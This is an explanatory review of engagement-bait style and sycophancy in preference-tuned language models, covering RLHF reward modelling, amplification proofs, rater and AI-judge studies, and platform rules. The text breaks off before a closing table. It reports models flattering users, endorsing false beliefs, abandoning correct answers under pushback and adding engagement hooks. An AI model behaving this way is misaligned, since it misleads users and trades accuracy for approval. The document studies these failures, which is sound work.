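# Engagement-bait style in preference-tuned language models and its effect on public discussion

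## What the style looks like and how models are trained on preferences

Companies that build chatbots usually train them on people's preferences. People compare or rate the model's replies, and developers adjust the model to write more of what people liked. Models trained this way often praise the person they are answering, repeat that person's point in stock phrasing, and end by inviting a response. This is called engagement-bait style, meaning writing whose form invites approval or a response whatever its content. Researchers have asked how much of the style comes from the training, and what happens to public discussion when people post such text online.

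Suppose a resident writes in a neighbourhood group that the city has cut the number 14 bus and that her mother can no longer get to the clinic. Here is a constructed reply, with letters marking its parts:

> (a) Thank you for raising this. It's such an important point, and you put it so well. (b) When a route disappears, people like your mother lose their way to the clinic. (c) This isn't just about a bus. It's about who gets to belong in this city. (d) What would you want the council to hear first?

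The reply opens with praise (a) and restates the poster's point without adding any facts (b). It then uses a stock contrast that could equally be about a closed library or a felled tree (c), and ends with a question (d). A less engaging reply might have been more useful if it gave the date of the next transport committee meeting.

These parts form three components that can occur separately. Validation is the praise and restatement, which affirm the poster's view; formula is the ready-made wording; and solicitation is the request for a response. Validation can be reasonable, since the poster may be right about the bus, and repeating someone's point can be a way to check one's understanding. It becomes sycophancy when a model agrees or flatters at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

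Measurements support keeping the components separate. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. A language model judged each reply for several behaviours, including flattery, deference (going along with a user's claims even when they are wrong or questionable) and "engagement hooks" (tactics that extend a conversation beyond what the user asked for). Across the models, flattery and deference correlate at only 0.58, so even within validation, praising the person and agreeing with the claim are partly different behaviours. Solicitation was less stable than either. When the researchers reworded prompts without changing their meaning, the verdict on engagement hooks flipped in 14 of 36 comparisons, against 4 of 36 for flattery. The main AI judge agreed with human annotators on only 70% of the flattery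 cases, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 90%, so automated counts of flattery are also imperfect.

In a training experiment at Meta, validation increased while solicitation decreased. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained partly to win "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to a chatbot's message. The model's replies became more cheerful, but they ended about half as often with a question such as "How can I help you further?"

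Researchers study each component differently. They can test validation in experiments, by asking raters to choose between a flattering reply and a plain one, or by showing people validating replies and measuring what they do next. To identify formula, they have to compare many texts, since anyone might write "this isn't just about a bus" once. To find solicitation, they can search posts for phrases like "comment below" or "follow for more". Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) did this with LinkedIn posts in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*.

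### Engagement bait, from Facebook to chatbots

In December 2017, well before chatbots became common, *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) announced a rule against posts that goad people into likes, shares and comments, such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" The tactic worked because Facebook's News Feed, the ranked list of posts that each user sees, showed posts to more people if they drew more interaction.

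Facebook's staff sorted hundreds of thousands of posts into categories to train a classifier to detect engagement bait, and the company began showing flagged posts to fewer people. Pages that repeatedly used engagement bait faced a stricter, page-wide penalty. The rule did not apply to requests for help, advice or recommendations, such as a missing-child report, a fundraiser or a question about travel. Facebook extended the rule to comments in November 2018 and to the audio of videos in January 2019.

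X has a similar rule for its revenue-sharing programme. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X removes accounts from the programme if they solicit engagement three or more times. X's head of product gave "I'll follow everyone who replies" as an example of such a post.

On these platforms, engagement bait means an explicit request for likes, comments, shares or follows. The bus reply would probably be allowed, because its closing question asks for an opinion, which is close to the requests for advice that Facebook exempted. Engagement-bait style is a wider category, and a platform that enforced its rule perfectly would still allow most of it.

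Journalists and users later applied the idea to chatbots, where the aim is to get the user to send another message rather than to rank higher in a feed. Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* uses "chatbait" for follow-up offers such as "Want me to create a shorter summary?" In March 2026 ChatGPT users complained about a cruder form, in which replies held back a tempting detail. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) for 16 March announce an update to GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…".

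The blog post *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* argues that those teasers probably come from the system prompt, the instructions a company places ahead of every conversation, rather than from preference tuning. Its author asked GPT-5 models how to rake a yard, a question that had often drawn teasers in ChatGPT, and got none in 450 runs without a system prompt. Another 864 runs on general questions, across eight models from three companies, also produced none, after the author overruled an automated judge in three cases. The teasers also seemed to appear in several models at once and later disappear from all of them together, which fits a changed instruction better than separate training runs. The author calls this last point speculative because it relies on when people posted complaints, and allows that training may have made the models easy to push into writing teasers.

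The runs without a system prompt did contain milder solicitation. GPT-5.4 mini offered to do related extra work in 70.6% of its answers, and Gemini 3 Flash in 6.3%. Whether such an offer is helpful or engagement bait depends on whether the user wanted it, which phrase counts don't measure.

### From base model to reward model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The base model may already have some of the style. Wu and colleagues note that the training text includes social media, so models may pick up patterns associated with popular posts.

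The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on example answers until it behaves like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". Answers written by an existing model contain that model's phrasing, so a new model can learn a formula from an older one even if no rater ever chose it.

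Preference tuning then trains the model to produce responses that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring responses more likely.

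The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of response A to the prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. During fitting, each comparison raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one. The change is largest when the reward model had scored the rejected response much higher than the chosen one.

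This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. A score indicates how likely raters were to pick a response over others, and is not an absolute measure of truth or usefulness. The formula also omits the raters' reasons, and the reward model can use any feature that tends to separate chosen responses from rejected ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example of such a feature, using a question about the health benefits of exercise. The plain answer says that research shows several. The sycophantic version opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Suppose that raters choose the version with praise 55 times out of 100 when the two are otherwise equal. To match this rate, the reward model scores that version 0.2 points higher, since σ(0.2) is about 0.55. The difference is small, but the reward model can add it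 to every response that opens with praise, and the language model is trained to increase those scores.

In practice, companies combine several scores. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response. The relative weights of these scores shape the model's final behaviour, so it matters what counts in the data as users liking a response.

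### Raters' choices, thumbs-up and behaviour

"Human feedback" can mean a paid rater's choice, a user's thumbs-up, or user behavior such as replying or coming back the next day. These record different things, but people often treat them as the same.

A paid rater reads two responses, usually to someone else's question, and picks one under written guidelines. This gives the direct comparison used in the formula. But the rater will not face the consequences of the answer, and Han and colleagues object that trained annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users care about.

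A thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question and applies to a single reply, with no alternative to compare it with. Few users give this kind of feedback. Only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a Love reaction. Han and colleagues labelled a message 1 if it had this reaction and 0 if it did not, so a reply that pleased a user who never reacts gets the same label as one that annoyed them. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the user's true preference (Y*) from the feedback that developers observe (Y), such as copying or liking a reply. Y depends on both Y* and whether the user gives feedback at all (T). If developers train on Y as though it were Y*, the reward model also learns which situations lead people to give feedback.

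In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a Love reaction, which probably explains why the tuned model asked fewer closing questions.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. Within days, the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The update included several other changes, and OpenAI believes that together they all weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Because the changes were made at the same time, the episode does not show how much the thumbs data contributed.

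Training on user behaviour requires no ratings. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked on an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. One of their schemes counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K set to 1, any answer is enough, even a complaint, while a reply that gave the user what they needed counts as unengaging if they then leave. A warm farewell that earns a heart at Meta would do badly under this scheme because the conversation ends there.

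The signals overlap somewhat. Han and colleagues found that new users of Meta's chatbot whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. The analysis controlled for how heavily people used the chatbot that day, but this is still a correlation. People who already enjoy a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often.

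An engagement objective is any training or product target that depends on users reacting, replying, returning or staying longer. Such a target can influence a model even if it isn't used in training. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their "usage patterns". The company launched its April 2025 update partly because these results were good, even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A company that repeatedly launches whichever version users respond to best is selecting for engagement, regardless of what its reward model is designed to score.

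### The chain from training to public discussion

The worry that preference tuning harms public discussion joins several claims together:

training signal → model style → text posted in public → effect on discussion

Studies generally test one link at a time. Researchers can test whether a signal produces a style by changing the signal and checking whether the replies change, as Han and colleagues did. Finding the style in a finished product is much weaker evidence, because pretraining text, model-written examples, a system prompt or the user's request could also have produced it.

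A person writes the prompt, edits the draft and decides whether to publish it, so a chatbot's conversational habits may not carry over into public posts. Wu and colleagues found that AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn asked for comments, shares and follows more often but ended with a question less often. This is hard to explain if chatbots' habit of ending with a question simply carries over into posts. Authors who badly want reach might also be more inclined both to use AI and to ask for comments.

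Measuring how posted text affects discussion takes more than counting reactions and comments, which shows that people responded but not whether anyone gave reasons, answered an opposing argument or changed their mind. Chatbots could also affect discussion without any public post. The resident with the bus complaint might talk it over with a chatbot in private, receive only agreement, and arrive at the council meeting surer of her case. A survey of platform content would miss this effect, so testing for it requires studying the people who receive validating replies.

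## Formal analysis: how optimisation enlarges a small preference for agreement

A reward model that scores agreeable replies slightly too high can produce a chatbot that agrees far more often than the raters wanted. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens and how large the effect is. They count a reply as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user's message states or implies. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." The model can confirm the guess, which is sycophantic, or correct it.

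### Reward minus a penalty

In RLHF, developers usually reward a model for high scores and penalise it for moving away from the model it started as. For a single prompt, training looks for the reply probabilities π(y) that maximise

average r(y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for reply y, and π_base(y) is the probability that the starting model would write y. Despite the subscript "base", the starting model has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the trained model's replies. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the trained model's reply probabilities move further from the starting model's. A larger β increases the optimisation pressure by shrinking the KL penalty.

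The best possible choice is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(βr(y))

where ∝ means that a constant, Z, divides the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why nothing does better, call this solution π*. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = (1/β) · [ln(π*(y)/π_base(y)) + ln Z]. Putting that into the objective turns it into (1/β) · ln Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

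Now suppose that the starting model agrees with the muscle claim 40% of the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing reply 62% of the time. Suppose also that all agreeing replies get one score and all corrections get another. (This is a simplification, since real scores also vary with wording, length and accuracy.) Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.49β):

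new odds = (0.40/0.60) × (0.62/0.38)^β

| Optimisation pressure β | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 8 | 97% |

By β = 4 the model agrees more often than raters chose agreement, and at still higher values it would almost never correct the user, even though raters chose the correction 38% of the time. If raters had instead chosen the correction 62% of the time, agreement at β = 4 would have fallen to about 9%. The value of β means little on its own, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

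### When a trait grows

Shapira and colleagues also prove a result that does without the simplification. Let g(y) measure some trait of a reply, such as 1 if it agrees and 0 if it doesn't. Then training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's replies, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore grows exactly when the starting model's agreeing replies tend to carry more of the exponential weight. In the muscle example at β = 1, the formula gives 0.40 × 0.60 × (1.63 − 1) / 1.25 ≈ 0.12, which is the rise from 40% to 52%.

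The factor 0.40 × 0.60 is largest when the starting model agrees half the time. If the model had agreed only 2% of the time, the same reward gap at β = 1 would have raised agreement to about 3%. If it had never agreed, agreement would have stayed at zero however strong the optimisation. Optimisation of this kind amplifies an existing tendency, so the formula cannot explain where the original 40% came from.

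Under weak pressure, a simpler test called the mean-gap condition applies. A yes-or-no trait grows if replies with the trait have a higher average reward than replies without it. Strong pressure can reverse the outcome, because the exponential gives so much weight to the best replies. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 0.5 its share of replies rises from 40% to 45%. At β = 2 its share falls to 11%, because the model has learned to write the high-scoring correction.

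A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N replies and keeping the one with the highest score. This best-of-N method changes a trait by N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U(y) is the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than y. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny advantage can have a large effect if it is consistent. With the two fixed scores of the muscle example, the developer gets a correction only if all N replies are corrections. The chance of agreement is therefore 1 − 0.6^N, or 64% for N = 2 and 87% for N = 4. If scores varied so much that the agreeing reply scored higher in only 62% of pairs containing one agreement and one correction, the best of two would agree 46% of the time.

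These proofs hold whether g measures the length of a reply, whether the reply ends with a question, or anything else. The Meta model trained on Love reactions asked fewer closing questions, as the formula predicts for a trait associated with lower reward.

Optimisation can make a trait more common even when no rater cares about it. Suppose the reward depends only on agreement, and half of the agreeing replies in the muscle example end with a question, compared with a fifth of the corrections. Closing questions would then rise from 32% of all replies to 45% at β = 4, because agreeing replies become more common. It is therefore risky to infer what raters liked from a model's habits.

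### How raters' bias gets into the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to raters' comparisons of replies. They assume unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it, so only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create the gap. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the mean reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement in such pairs.

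Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons even when its average log-odds of winning are negative. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 62% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it loses 99.5% of the time. Raters would choose agreement in 56% of comparisons, but the average log-odds would be slightly negative, and weak optimisation would reduce agreement. Real preferences may also fail to fit any set of scores, for instance if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A bias towards agreement still produces a reward gap in that case if the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors.

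Raters who like to see users affirmed could push the reward towards agreement with both supporters and opponents of a policy, so a dataset with a balanced range of opinions would not remove this bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might have such a bias. A rater may find an agreeing reply kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same misconception as the user. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, as with a thumbs-up, but this remains a conjecture.

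### Reward gaps in open reward models

To find out how common these gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), TriviaQA (trivia) and AQuA (algebra problems). They either added a user's mistaken guess or had the user challenge the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

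Agreeing with the user's mistake had a higher average score than correcting it on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correcting it scored higher on the rest. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three public reward models, so the larger ones were no better, and it was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges.

The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to a different model, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell where corrections had scored higher. Because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the replies, the result mainly confirms that a reward gap measured on one model's replies carries over to another's. In a separate comparison of only one pair of models, the Llama model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

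The gaps may partly reflect tone, because the instruction to support the user probably also made replies more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. They collected no ratings, so the claim that biased raters produce a biased reward depends on the proofs and on other people's studies of raters. The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that would stop the amplification.

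### Does preference tuning raise sycophancy in practice?

The main objection to this account is that models are already sycophantic before RLHF, and that RLHF barely changes this. Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave the first evidence for this objection in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on politics, philosophy or language-processing research. As Yao, Parihar and colleagues summarise the result in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), large pretrained models already agreed with the user's opinion, and RLHF neither increased nor reduced this agreement.

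Other early results were mixed. Yao and colleagues report that in 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reran the research-opinion questions on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy, but found clear agreement in later instruction-tuned models. Supervised training alone can increase agreement. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that Google's PaLM-8B repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often after instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning.

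Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed Anthropic's Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning. The model was sycophantic at the start, and during training it became more likely to give warmer feedback on arguments the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. This is consistent with the covariance result, because the outcome depends on the starting model and the prompts as well as the reward. Sharma and colleagues add that this reward model did not train out the sycophancy, as one that strongly discouraged it should have.

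The strongest recent evidence for the objection comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. The developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a variant of it, rather than RLHF with a separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it has the same reward-minus-penalty objective, so the algebra above still applies. The table gives sycophancy scores in per cent for the base, supervised fine-tuned and preference-tuned copies of each model.

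| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user argues | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

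Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The bottom row is closest to the validation found in engagement-bait style, and nearly all of its increase came with supervised fine-tuning. After that stage, OLMo 3's largest rise in opinion agreement was 11.7 points. It came from later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which does not use human approval.

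These results suggest that preference tuning isn't the main direct source of sycophancy in these three models. It could still be an indirect source, because preference-tuned models wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data, and a new model could copy habits that an older one acquired through RLHF. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. Pretraining text collected since 2022 also contains many chatbot conversations, so even a recent base model may have picked up some of those habits. Perez and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, since their models came before ChatGPT.

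The answer also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five families and separated two kinds of sycophancy. The first is deferring to a claim in the prompt. Every base model already did this, and base models gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. The second, giving up an answer after the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every model after supervised fine-tuning or later training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence. Preference tuning made OLMo 2 give way more often and Tülu 3 less often.

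One pipeline does show a large increase at the preference stage. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions it had answered correctly. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points for the same model and stage. They used mathematical and medical questions with rebuttals that escalated to cited evidence, and the model already gave way about 60% of the time before DPO.

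Blank and colleagues then looked for the cause and found no preference for agreement in the data. An AI judge found that 5.9% of the preferred replies agreed with the user's stance, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time. However, in half of the data, a large model had written every preferred reply and a much smaller model every rejected one. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on that half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were preferred.

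OLMo 3 apparently learned to resemble the large model in general, including how it responds to a challenge. This fits the covariance result, because replies typical of the large model earned more reward and giving in was typical of that model. It does not fit the explanation based on biased raters. A developer could therefore remove every flattering example from a preference dataset and still get a more sycophantic model.

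All of these open models are small, and none of their developers trained on live user feedback. OpenAI used such feedback, along with other changes, in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and that single update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Small average effects in open models therefore don't rule out large ones in commercial products.

Averages can also hide how preference tuning changes a model's answers to individual questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved copies from 30 model lineages, each running from early pretraining to a released model, using short moral dilemmas in which the user disputes the model's verdict. In most lineages, the model already gave way before any post-training, and the rate typically changed by about 11 percentage points between base model and release, rising in some lineages and falling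 in others. But which questions a released model gave way on was determined mostly during its own fine-tuning and preference tuning. For Tülu 3 8B, the copy from just after preference tuning predicted these questions far better than a different model trained from the same base. Shapira and colleagues' reward models favoured agreement on some prompts and correction on others, and such a mixture could make a model more sycophantic on particular questions while leaving the average almost unchanged.

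## Tests of raters and reward models: which features win approval

Preference tuning makes a feature more common when replies with that feature tend to earn more reward. To find such features, some researchers write pairs of replies that differ in one respect and record which reply wins. Others search large collections of past comparisons for what the winning replies have in common.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

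Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers to test five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer with more of one feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. Raters and models compared the two rewrites, not the original, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. In the sycophancy pairs, the first rewrite had to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without being "over the top".

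The length, structure and jargon pairs used questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people ask a question, compare two models' replies and vote for one. The sycophancy pairs used questions that contain an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness pairs used questions about language-processing research. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, and crowd workers judged the rest.

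For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these choices with the scores of four open reward models, using two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model, or the human majority, prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently. A reward model that picks the jargon-heavy reply as often as people do, but in different pairs, has the same skew as people but is still miscalibrated.

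On average, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The models chose the longer reply in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the reply with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the vague reply in about 61% of pairs and differed from the human majority in more than half. The models differed least from people on structure, in about 15% of pairs, because people liked it too. They chose the structured reply in 89.5% of pairs.

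To see where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the dataset behind all four reward models. When only one of the two replies was structured, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The study's own raters, who did not produce these labels, disliked jargon when it was the main difference between two replies. In ordinary replies, jargon may accompany expertise, so a reward model can learn to reward the jargon even if people were choosing the expertise. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

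A reward model can pick up such a preference from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on about 70,000 comparisons from which they had removed replies containing lists. It chose a reply with a list over the same reply without one 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%.

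Developers can train reward models against a feature they don't want, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did so with some success. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can shift the training pressure onto another feature.

### AI judges like flattery more than people do

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people chose the sycophantic reply only about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. These results don't show a clear preference for flattery, which would have explained a lot of engagement-bait style. But three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which the researchers used to judge which reply was better, chose the sycophantic one about 75–85% of the time.

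The human raters seem to have been indifferent to flattery rather than firmly divided between good and bad flattery. Among the 85 sycophancy pairs with a majority for one version, the published agreement rate implies only 19 unanimous votes. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous about 21 times. The human majority on these pairs is therefore close to noise, so the reward models' 40.6% miscalibration on sycophancy is weak evidence that they are at fault. The result also applies only to fairly mild flattery.

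The difference matters because developers often use AI judges in place of human raters, who are slower and more expensive. GPT-4, for example, labelled the widely used preference dataset UltraFeedback. Suppose a model flatters the user in 40% of its replies before preference tuning, and that only flattery affects a reply's score. If human raters are evenly split, the reward gap is zero and the share stays at 40% however strong the optimisation. If an AI judge picks the flattering reply 80% of the time, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(1.39β), where a larger β means stronger optimisation, so the share rises to 73% at β = 1 and 91% at β = 2. Switching from human raters to an AI judge could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that the raters did not have. Testing the finished model with a similar judge would probably not reveal the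 problem, since that judge would also score flattery highly.

On some features, AI judges differ less from people than this. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how strongly a group of raters favours a trait. The number amounts to wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, so a strength of 0.10 means that in 100 comparisons the reply with more of the trait won 10 more than it lost. On one shared set of comparisons, the strength for longer replies was 0.30–0.32 for expert raters, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Replacing non-experts with this AI judge would therefore change the preference for length only a little, while replacing experts would change it more.

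An AI judge's choices also depend on its instructions. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for desirable values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

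The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge that used these rubrics. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained to favour the opposites. Agreeing inappropriately meant endorsing or failing to challenge a claim that called for correction or qualification. The difference had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10, and by the end it was in the same direction for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

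These effects are modest, and the researchers picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can accidentally reward unwarranted agreement by asking an AI judge for something that sounds good.

### Agreement in past comparisons

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues provided early evidence that people reward agreement. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, friendlier or more concise. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from a weighted sum of these labels. It was right on 71.3% of comparisons held back for testing, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter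 preference model trained on the same dataset.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of a reply winning, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chance of winning. With everything else equal, no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

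Sharma and colleagues also tested raters on 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and raters chose between a reply that convincingly agreed and one that explained the mistake. Raters tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The preference model used to train Claude 2 also usually preferred an explained correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it chose the sycophantic reply 95% of the time. This suggests that much of those replies' appeal came from their detail and persuasiveness. The researchers made the test hard by selecting each sycophantic reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and by not letting raters look anything up.

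Much of what people ask chatbots has no correct answer, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the image a person wants to maintain in front of others. The study compared 11 models' answers to 3,027 requests for advice with crowdsourced human answers, using GPT-4o to label three behaviours. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority label of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time.

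| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing without challenge | 88% | 60% |

Some of this could be appropriate kindness, and crowdsourced answers are not necessarily ideal. So the researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by readers. The gap between models and people was about as large on these posts. In another test, the researchers gave the models each side of the same dispute in turn. In 48% of cases, on average, the models told both parties that they were not at fault, which no consistent moral standard can explain.

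Cheng and colleagues then looked for the same behaviours in preference datasets. Among replies to 1,445 advice requests, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Indirect language appeared in 58% of preferred and 54% of rejected replies. The shares that accepted the user's framing, 18% and 19%, did not differ significantly. A sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF had the same pattern, with validation in 5% of preferred and 4% of rejected replies.

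Preference data therefore favour validation, but only slightly compared with the 50-point gap between models and people. Amplification and supervised fine-tuning could each account for part of that gap. The preference data do not explain why models accept the user's framing so often. The advice comparisons are also not purely human, since UltraFeedback was one of the three sources.

None of these comparisons separates warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user. In the most recent analysis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI grader assess the user's claim and how far each reply agreed with it. The grader's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

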